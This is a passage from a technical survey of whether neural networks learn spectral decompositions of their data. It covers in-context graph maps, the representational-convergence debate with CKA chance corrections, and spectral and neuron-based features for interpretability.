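To test whether the map affects predictions, Park and colleagues shifted a word's vector along the first three principal components until it matched another word's position. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 77% of the time on the ring and 68% on the grid, up from about 20% without the shift. So the model uses information in these components, but it may not use distances, because a position on the map also identifies a word. An induction circuit that received the shifted vector could look up the other word and copy what had followed it.

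*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) adds that the map isn't always in the same subspace, even when the same words occupy the same positions and only the random walk differs. That would make it harder for later layers to read the map in a fixed way.

A model that can use the map should be able to answer questions that it couldn't answer by copying. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They first varied only where the random walk appeared. The models reliably continued a walk that was part of their own reply, but they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though their vectors matched the graph equally well in both cases.

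The second test required the map more directly. After a random walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it in the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4×4 grid, they got about 40% right for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, guessing any word that had appeared next to the given word would be right about 30% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule itself. The models' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the map doesn't carry over fully to the new task.

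These failures fit the view that the map is largely a by-product of reading a random walk. A model may still use the map sometimes, since 40% on the two-step rule is far above chance among 16 words. Lepori and colleagues also tested the leading reasoning models of early 2026, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found that they had some success but weren't reliable. Even a perfect score would not show that these models' internal vectors form a usable map, because the models can reconstruct the grid in writing.

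## Do different models converge on the same decomposition?

If networks decompose an operator that depends only on the data, models trained on similar data should learn similar representations, even when their architectures differ. Many pairs of models do have representations that are more similar than expected by chance. But the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how to interpret the measurements.

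### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the debate by proposing that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences.

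Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 nearest images in the vision model and the 10 nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

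Their theoretical argument concerns a contrastive learner that is trained on a sequence of events to tell observations close together in time from random pairs. As with word2vec, the ideal inner product of two vectors is the PMI of the two observations plus a constant. Suppose one learner is trained on photographs of the events and another on sentences describing them. If each event has its own photograph and its own sentence, two photographs occur together as often as the matching sentences do, so the PMI values are the same for both learners. Subtracting the average vector removes the constants, so the two learners' ideal vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection and have the same principal components.

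This argument assumes that there are finitely many distinct events, and that each learner reaches the optimum with enough features to reproduce the whole table. It also assumes that adding some constant to every entry of the PMI table can leave it with no negative eigenvalues. The four-input example meets this condition, because only the constant function has a negative eigenvalue and adding 0.24 removes it. Real text may not meet it, because adding a constant can remove at most one negative eigenvalue, and the similar Wikipedia matrix $M^\star$ has many.

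The least realistic assumption is that both learners' observations correspond one-to-one with the underlying events. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech, and a short caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Suppose the captions in the four-input example use "pet" for both cats and dogs. The PMI of "pet" with itself is $\ln 1.6\approx0.47$, while the vision learner's PMI is still 0.69 for two cats and 0.18 for a cat and a dog. The leading function separates animals from vehicles for both learners, with singular value 0.6, but only the vision learner can also separate cats from dogs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that longer captions brought the language models closer to the vision models.

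*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the philosophical label. In the argument, models converge toward a co-occurrence statistic of the data, which doesn't establish that they recover a reality behind the data. Because the target is this statistic, changing how often things occur together in the training data would change it.

### How width and depth inflate similarity

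Neighbour overlap looks only at the closest items. The usual global measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the complete Gram matrices of two models for the same inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, write it in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\kappa_j\,(u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\kappa_j^2}}.$$

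Here $u_i$ is the vector of one model's $i$th component values on the inputs, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is that component's variance. $w_j$ and $\kappa_j$ are the same quantities for the other model. The score is close to 1 if the two models share their largest components and those components have similar relative variances in both.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can have higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. With many dimensions and few inputs, unrelated directions overlap by chance. For example, two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs, each with 1,024 dimensions of equal variance, have an expected CKA of about 0.5. Real models concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but it can still grow with width. For neighbour overlap,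 which compares each input's 10 nearest neighbours among the other 1,023 inputs, the chance level is $10/1023$ at any width.

Depth inflates scores too, because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, any of which could score high by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

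1. Compute the highest score over all pairs of layers for the correctly matched images and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same new order in every layer, and compute the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take as the threshold $\tau$ a score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Replace the original score $s$ with $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or with 0 if $s$ is below the threshold.

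A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The trend also largely disappeared for other global measures, including SVCCA, which applies CCA to the main principal components of each model. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

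### What global and local agreement would show

If two models share a leading subspace, they should agree on the global arrangement of inputs, because the leading components describe the broadest differences between inputs. Shared nearest neighbours provide little information about how groups of inputs are arranged. Suppose that in both models, the nearest neighbours of every dog photograph show dogs of its breed, but one model arranges the breeds by size and the other by colour. Their neighbour lists might match perfectly, but their leading components would differ.

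However, models could agree even if their agreement doesn't increase with size. If small and large models shared the leading components equally well, corrected CKA would be high at every size and show no trend. The result of Gröger and colleagues mainly challenges the idea that larger models get closer to a common optimum.

CKA can also miss a shared subspace. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show this with linear autoencoders, whose optimal features span the leading principal components of the data. The decoder can undo any invertible stretching of the features, so the loss doesn't fix their relative sizes. Under plain gradient descent, the starting weights largely determine the stretching. At every finite sample size they tried, none of 48 pairs of runs passed their tests for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. But with at least 4,096 training examples,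 the features from different runs reliably spanned nearly the same subspace. A small penalty on large weights made the distances agree as well. The CCA score from the abalone experiment ignores such stretching, so it better measures whether runs share a subspace, though it too needs a correction for chance.

### Agreement on a few broad components

Koepke and colleagues question how local the neighbour evidence is. An image's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 assorted images are the closest 1%, and may share only a broad category with it. When the researchers searched 15 million images, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between two models of the same kind fell by at most half as the collection grew to a million. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers lengthened the neighbour lists to 1% of the collection.

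They then looked for the components on which the models agree. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet with generated captions of about 500 words, kept only the largest few principal components of each model, and compared the rank order of all pairwise distances. The correlation between the vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Across 12 language models and two levels of detail, the correlation peaked at three components in 23 of 24 cases.

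Two vision models, or two language models, continue to agree when the later components are included, so these components aren't just noise. Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models at first, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap. Vision and language models therefore seem to share a few broad components but organise the finer distinctions differently.

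This supports a shared leading subspace more directly than neighbour overlap does, but it covers only three components of representations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Those three components account for about 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA, so CKA can be high even when the rest of the representation differs greatly between models.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

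*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap changes two things at once, because CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap generally rose with model capability, even after the correction. The trend weakened when shared links also had to have similar lengths, and when shared neighbours had to be at similar distances.

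Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the new measure mostly duplicates the local one.

They also raise a more serious objection, that the correction itself can reverse a trend. The highest real score may come from a pair of layers with a low chance level, but after shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the pair with the highest chance level. The reversal can happen if that level rises quickly as models grow. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has 0.40 and 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the small model appears to agree more.

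Shi and colleagues found that this happens with real models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the original score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared the middle layers or the last layers instead of searching for the best pair, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are weak evidence individually because each family had only three model sizes.

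The correction is still a valid test of whether the best match between two models exceeds chance, but this objection makes it weak evidence that global similarity doesn't grow with size. Even the uncorrected trends are sensitive to how extreme values are handled. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving out the clipping of extreme values changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. All four values were computed after subtracting the average shuffled score. Neither global convergence nor its absence is well established yet.

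### Explanations without a shared SVD

Models can also resemble each other for reasons that don't involve an SVD. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that a model's vector for an input is approximately a sum of directions for a few attributes, such as "animal" or "brown". The inner product of two inputs' vectors then depends mainly on how many attributes the inputs share. An input will have similar close neighbours in two good models, but distances can differ because the strength of each attribute varies between models.

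One study compared vision and language models using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The resulting features often agreed better between the two kinds of model than the original vectors did. The list isn't an SVD, because each input uses only a few of the directions, and they can't all be perpendicular when they outnumber the representation's dimensions.

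Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation for the effect of width. They found that the learned directions are closer to perpendicular in wider models, which would reduce interference between attributes and make the models more alike. This suggests that part of the increase in similarity with width could be real, though it doesn't invalidate the shuffling, which uses the models' actual vectors.

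Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They generated two artificial languages from rules arranged in levels. The upper levels, which stand for meaning, were the same in both languages, while the lower levels and the vocabulary differed. A model has to infer the hidden variables at the upper levels to predict the next token as well as possible. Translated sentences share these variables, so they have similar neighbours.

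The theory predicts that similarity peaks in the middle layers, since the early layers process a particular language and the last layers produce it. Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, even when each was trained on only one language. The open model OLMo-3-7B showed it for English and Polish. The SVD theories of cross-entropy describe the features just before the output, so they don't explain why similarity is highest in the middle. The two accounts may still be compatible. In Li and colleagues' model of captions, for instance, the singular functions on the photograph side span the indicators of the hidden classes.

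### Similar models can decompose different operators

Even if two models do perform a decomposition, their similarity doesn't show that they decompose the same operator. Consider three encoders for the four-input example, each with enough features to represent all three non-constant functions:

- Encoder A minimises the spectral contrastive loss, so its inner products are the density ratios.
- Encoder B has inner products equal to the PMI plus a constant, as in Huh and colleagues' argument.
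- Encoder C minimises a non-contrastive loss on the same pairs as A, so each non-constant feature has variance 1.

Models A and C span the same leading functions of the same operator, while B factorises a different matrix. But A has a higher CKA with B (0.98) than with C (0.87). The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in both A and B, whereas in C all four inputs are equally far apart.

Shi and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. The density ratio and the PMI rank pairs of inputs in the same order. In an idealised setting, they show that a learner with the spectral contrastive loss and one with the standard softmax loss end up with the same ordering of all distances, but not the same distances. This result does not explain why neighbours match better than global geometry in real networks. When they trained image networks with the two losses, even the neighbours differed in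 all 64 pairs of runs. In pretrained vision and language models, fitting one model's distances with any increasing function of the other's explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit.

The evidence therefore suggests that vision and language models share a subspace of about three broad components, but not the finer ones. Models of the same kind agree on much more, as we would expect if they decompose the same operator. But they also have similar training data and often similar architectures, so we can't tell how much of this agreement comes from the data and how much from the network's own kernel. Identifying the operator would require comparing the shared components with singular functions computed from the training data, which none of these studies did.

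## Can spectral components serve as features for interpretability?

To work out how a network computes its outputs, interpretability researchers need to divide its internal vectors into parts that each have a meaning. Spectral components are an attractive choice because they can be computed without labels or extra training and ranked by size. So far, they seem more useful for finding the subspace that a family of related concepts shares than for finding the individual concepts within it.

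To find features for interpretability, researchers have decomposed the distribution of the training text, the kernel of the trained network, and the network's weight matrices. Only the first approach decomposes the data.

### Modes of the training text

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat the probabilities of the next token $y$ after a context $x$ as a large table and take its SVD:

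$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,v_\alpha(x)\,u_\alpha(y).$$

Each term, called a mode, pairs a pattern of contexts, $v_\alpha$, with a pattern of continuations, $u_\alpha$. The decomposition weights contexts by their frequency but weights all tokens equally, so the modes aren't quite the singular functions of the expectation operator. The modes match the functions that squared-error training on one-hot next tokens would select if the output layer had no bias term.

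One of Chen and Murfet's examples is the absolute bigram, a context that always has the same continuation. If every context in a text were like this, each token would have its own mode, with a singular value equal to the square root of the token's frequency. A token that makes up 4% of the text would have a singular value of 0.2, and one that makes up 0.01% would have a singular value of 0.01. Under the expectation operator, the singular values would all be 1. In the Pile, a large public collection of text, Chen and Murfet found modes that involve punctuation, infinitives and line breaks.

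Chen and Murfet drop the small modes and call the simplified distribution that remains the effective true distribution. They use it to interpret the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ of a trained model. The volume of weights near the model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. They prove that practical estimates of $\lambda$ are insensitive to modes below a certain size, assuming that the model's gradients respond only weakly to such modes. This result is about the estimates, so a network may still have learned a small mode that they miss.

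Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, connect the modes to parts of a network. They measure susceptibilities, which estimate how an attention head would respond if $y$ followed $x$ slightly more often in the training data. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and compute how a quantity that belongs to the head varies with the loss on that token. The values for all heads form a vector $\chi_{xy}$, which they prove is a sum over pairs of modes:

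$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi.$$

The coefficients $v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$ depend only on the data. The vectors $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ describe the model's response to each pair of modes, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero.

Gordon and colleagues illustrate the modes with sentences that end in a full stop, followed by either a capitalised word or a line break. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of context, in which the chance of a capitalised word is 90%, 50% and 10%. The first mode predicts 50% for all three. The second mode adds 40 percentage points for the first kind, subtracts 40 for the third and leaves the second unchanged. Two full stops that are both very likely to be followed by a line break therefore have similar coefficients, and the equation implies that the network's heads respond to them similarly.

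To see whether such groups exist, Gordon and colleagues measured 780,000 token sequences in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They used a clustering method and found 510 interpretable groups, such as opening brackets in mathematical functions, the exponent 2, and full stops at the ends of sentences. Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. The groups also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

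This is good evidence that the model treats these patterns differently, but weak evidence that the patterns are SVD modes. The equation follows from linearity, so it would hold for any complete set of perpendicular functions, not only the modes. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the modes directly, because nobody knows the full distribution $q(y\mid x)$. The correspondence between the clusters and dominant modes is therefore a hypothesis.

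### Eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel

A trained network's neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input affects the output on another, is easier to obtain. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed this kernel from networks that had already been trained. The kernel's values for every pair of inputs in a dataset form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every input, so it is a candidate feature.

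Lin first used networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve the task by turning each number into waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and combining these into waves that depend on $a+b$. Each wave has one of 14 frequencies and is either a sine or a cosine, which makes 28 waves for each number.

In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the kernel's eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. The eigenvectors in the first block spanned the waves in $a$ and $b$, and those in the second spanned the waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. Out of a possible 28, the overlap was 27.5 with the waves in $a$ and 26.5 with those in $a+b$, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

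This network also showed grokking, a delayed jump in performance on new examples. It fitted all its training examples while still getting every new example wrong, then learned to solve new examples between about the 75th and 100th passes through the data. The overlap between the second block and the waves in $a+b$ started small and rose fastest around the beginning of this jump.

The first block is weak evidence about learning, because it was there before training. Lin explains that with one-hot inputs, part of the kernel is zero unless two examples share a number. The kernel is also the same for all values of that number, so shifting those values doesn't change it, and its eigenvectors are waves for the same reason as those of the months. The second block developed during training, but the 28 waves in $a+b$ span every mean-zero function of the correct answer. Overlap with their span therefore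 shows that the kernel has aligned with the answer, but not that the network uses waves.

A one-layer transformer gave a more specific result. Such a transformer uses only a few frequencies, which depend on its random starting weights; in the run Lin analysed, they were 1 and 12. The top five eigenvectors of the kernel for the output matrix had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in $a+b$ at those two frequencies. Alignment with the answer alone wouldn't single out 2 of the 14 frequencies, so this kernel contains information about the method the network learned.

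Lin then ran Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, on 1,024 short passages from TinyStories. Each passage had grammatical labels for the next word, such as "verb" or "plural". At each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 kernel eigenvectors and the top 25 principal components of the model's internal vectors. For each label, Lin picked the best direction of each kind on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the chance that a passage with the label ranks above one without it.

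| Label of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 labels, all except third person. Both methods did far better than chance, and they mostly differed by a few points. The comparison may favour the kernel somewhat, because Lin chose passages where the model's predicted word had the same part of speech as the real next word. The kernel measures changes in the model's predictions, while PCA uses only the model's internal vectors. Lin notes that these results are correlational, since no experiment tested the effect of changing the model along an eigenvector.

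### Singular vectors of the weights

In 2022, interpretability researchers took the SVD of individual weight matrices in GPT-2, compared each singular vector with the model's output vectors for all tokens, and listed the tokens that matched best. Many of the lists had a clear theme. One attention head had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. By their count, 70 to 80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers were interpretable, while random matrices gave lists without any theme. Deleting a singular vector also changed the model's scores for the related tokens more than its scores for other tokens.

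These lists suggest that the matrix handles related words together. They are not evidence that the network has learned an SVD of its data, because every matrix has singular vectors.

A single layer's singular values can even rank directions in the wrong order. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer linear network for the four-input example multiplies the animal–vehicle direction by 1 and the cat–dog direction by 2, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.1. The whole network then has the correct singular values, 0.6 for animal–vehicle and 0.2 for cat–dog, but the first layer's top singular vector is the cat–dog direction. Many other pairs of layers compute the same function but have different singular vectors.

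In Saxe and colleagues' theory, this doesn't happen, because small starting weights keep the two layers balanced. Each layer's singular values are then the square roots of the network's, in the same order. But the theory covers only linear networks, which are very different from GPT-2.

### Three features in two dimensions

The main argument against all these decompositions is that singular vectors are perpendicular, so a space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ of them, and a network may need to represent more than $d$ concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by using directions that are not perpendicular, which causes little interference if only a few concepts are active at once.

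Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the game of rock, paper, scissors as an illustration. The three concepts share a plane, and their vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

$$r=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad p=\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad s=(-1,0).$$

The three concept directions lie in a plane, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two. If the concepts are equally common, the data have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes.

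Unequal frequencies remove the tie but don't solve the problem. Suppose rock is active in 3% of inputs, paper in 2% and scissors in 1%, independently of each other. PCA then returns two definite axes, on which the concepts have these coordinates:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.97 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| Second component | −0.26 | −0.71 | 0.97 |

The first component mainly contrasts rock with paper, and the second mainly contrasts scissors with paper. Neither corresponds to one concept, and paper has no component of its own.

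The data contain enough information to find the three directions. In about 98% of the inputs with any active concept, exactly one concept is active, so the vector points at a corner of the triangle. A method that looks for a set of directions and describes each input with only a few of them would find the corners. PCA doesn't find them because it uses only the covariance.

A nonlinear network can also recover the concepts without error in these cases. The inner product of $r$ with itself is 1, and with $p$ or $s$ it is $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU neuron with weights $r$ therefore outputs 1 for rock and 0 for the other two.

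This example doesn't contradict the theorems about leading subspaces, because the two principal components span the plane and so preserve all the information in it. Ivanov and colleagues recommend spectral methods for finding such planes. They add a second game, heads or tails, whose two concepts point in opposite directions along a third axis. The matrix $WW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the five concept vectors, has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis. Its eigenvectors therefore separate the two games, but not the moves within each game. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that features in a standard toy model of superposition sort into separate eigenspaces when the network has too few dimensions. The theory offers a tool for studying large language models, whose true features are unknown, but it does not yet offer a result of this kind for them.

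### Sparse dictionaries compared with PCA

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared the two approaches on the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token and converts a model's final hidden vector into logits. They trained a sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions like a sparse autoencoder's, to reconstruct each token's vector. They fitted one dictionary for each of three Pythia models and one for OLMo-2-7B, and each dictionary covered 32 stages of its model's training.

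The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance, and each token used only about 1 to 2% of the directions at any stage. In the Pythia models, PCA needed far more components to explain as much. A sparse feature also applies to only some tokens, so it identifies a group of words as well as a direction, whereas nearly every token has a non-zero value on a principal component.

PCA's poorer fit is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, which is about fits in which all tokens share the same $d$ directions. A dictionary can use different directions for each token, chosen from a much longer list. Similarly, each corner of the triangle needs only one direction from a list of three, but two principal components. Counting only the directions in use makes the dictionary's description look more compact than it is, because it must also record which directions each token uses. Still, the result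 suggests that the token vectors form many small overlapping groups, which a few shared axes describe poorly.

Sparsity doesn't fully determine the axes in practice either. He and colleagues note that two sparse dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features.

Dictionaries also suit some concepts badly. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data containing spheres, rings and other curved shapes. Depending on how many directions each point could use, the autoencoder gave every point its own feature, used a few shared features as coordinates, or did something in between. In real networks, Goodfire found the intermediate case. One feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each covered only part of a curve that represents temperature. For variables like temperature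 or the month of the year, a few principal components show the whole shape, while a dictionary divides it into pieces that someone has to reassemble.

### Are single neurons already interpretable?

A network also has its own axes, one for each neuron. Theories that determine only a subspace leave the axes within it free to rotate, so they give no reason to expect the neuron axes to be meaningful. For several years, the evidence seemed consistent with this. In a widely cited 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

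Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this picture was wrong. Cammarata's team at Goodfire examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated the positive and negative outputs of each neuron separately. They estimate that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. With modern changes to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

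Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs for each passage, in the parts of the network that specialise in different inputs, raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of single neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or a random one. The paper also reports that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

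*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of the name "John", though the inputs seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

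*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%, compared with about 8% in Tigges and colleagues' test. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest because it has more neurons in total. Needing this many neurons makes the computation behind a single prediction harder to follow, but it doesn't show that the individual neurons are hard to interpret.

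*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components were more complete and more interpretable than neurons. AlexNet lacks the architectural changes that made InceptionV1's neurons interpretable, so this result may not hold for current models.

### How a spectral subspace can have meaningful axes

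The findings about neurons and the theorems about subspaces are compatible, partly because they concern different places in a network. Features can be rotated freely where a linear layer takes them as input, since that layer can undo the rotation. The neurons in these studies are in a transformer's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, so rotating the vector before the nonlinearity changes the result even if we undo the rotation afterward. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$.

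de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the axes of the hidden vectors at various layers, where the theory leaves more freedom. They showed the same 627 sentences to 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the single coordinate of another model that correlated with it most strongly, and then measured the correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model's vectors at random, which preserves all distances.

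The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also correlated more strongly with brain scans of people reading the sentences, averaging 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052 after rotation. In both kinds of comparison, an optimised rotation gave higher correlations than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes are "partially canonical".

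One possible cause is the optimizer. Plain gradient descent treats all rotations of these vectors alike, but Adam adjusts its step for each weight separately, which distinguishes some axes from others even if the loss doesn't. The small size of the effect fits the theory fairly well. Most of the similarity between single coordinates survives a random rotation, so the axes at these points in the network are largely arbitrary.

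The data's leading singular functions could therefore determine which subspace a network learns, while sparsity or a nonlinearity selects the axes within it. In the four-input example, a 45-degree rotation turned the constant and the animal–vehicle contrast into an animal detector and a vehicle detector. If we first scale the two original features to the same size, each detector is exactly zero for the other category. The two pairs span the same subspace, but a method that optimizes for sparse features would return the detectors, while one that orders features by singular value would return the original pair.

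*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies this idea to real models with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method. ICA starts from the principal components and rescales them to have equal variance, so that variance no longer distinguishes one direction from another. It then looks for the rotation that makes each coordinate as non-Gaussian as possible. ICA uses this criterion because mixtures of many independent quantities tend to look Gaussian, while a feature that is near zero for most tokens and large for a few does not.

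Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million internal vectors from each of three small language models. ICA was consistently better than PCA at identifying a concept from only a few coordinates, and about as good as published sparse autoencoders, which take much more compute to train. It was also better than those autoencoders at disrupting one concept and not others when a small or medium number of components were removed.

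These results suggest that variance is a poor guide to which axes are meaningful, even though the ICA components are linear combinations of the principal components. They don't show that the subspace comes from the data's SVD, because Liu and Han kept as many components as they could fit and tested only the choice of axes. ICA also can't return more components than there are dimensions, so it would find at most two directions in the rock–paper–scissors plane.

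### What causal tests would add

Most of the evidence for spectral components shows that they correlate with something recognisable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

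Research on neurons is further ahead than research on spectral components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap) steered a model's behaviour by adding the output vectors of selected neurons to its internal vectors. This worked about as well as methods that require training.

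A comparable test for spectral components would delete one component and measure which predictions change. The right control is to delete a random direction in the subspace the components span. If deleting a singular vector has no more specific an effect, the network uses the subspace but not its spectral axes. To test the weaker claim that the subspace matters at all, one could delete all of it and compare the damage with that from deleting other subspaces of equal variance.

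In the rock–paper–scissors example, deleting the first principal component leaves the rock vector with 26% of its length, the paper vector with 71% and the scissors vector with 97%. The network would lose most of its information about rock and some about paper. With the correct sparse dictionary, one can instead subtract the rock vector only from inputs where rock is active, which leaves paper and scissors unchanged when they occur alone.

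None of these interventions would show that a component comes from the data. To show that, one would have to change the data and retrain the network, for example by altering how often a line break follows a full stop while keeping the overall frequency of each the same. If the text is small and controlled, its modes are easy to compute before and after the change. If the theory is right, the network's leading subspace should change as the modes do. Susceptibilities estimate the response to such a change without retraining, so the experiment could also test their accuracy.
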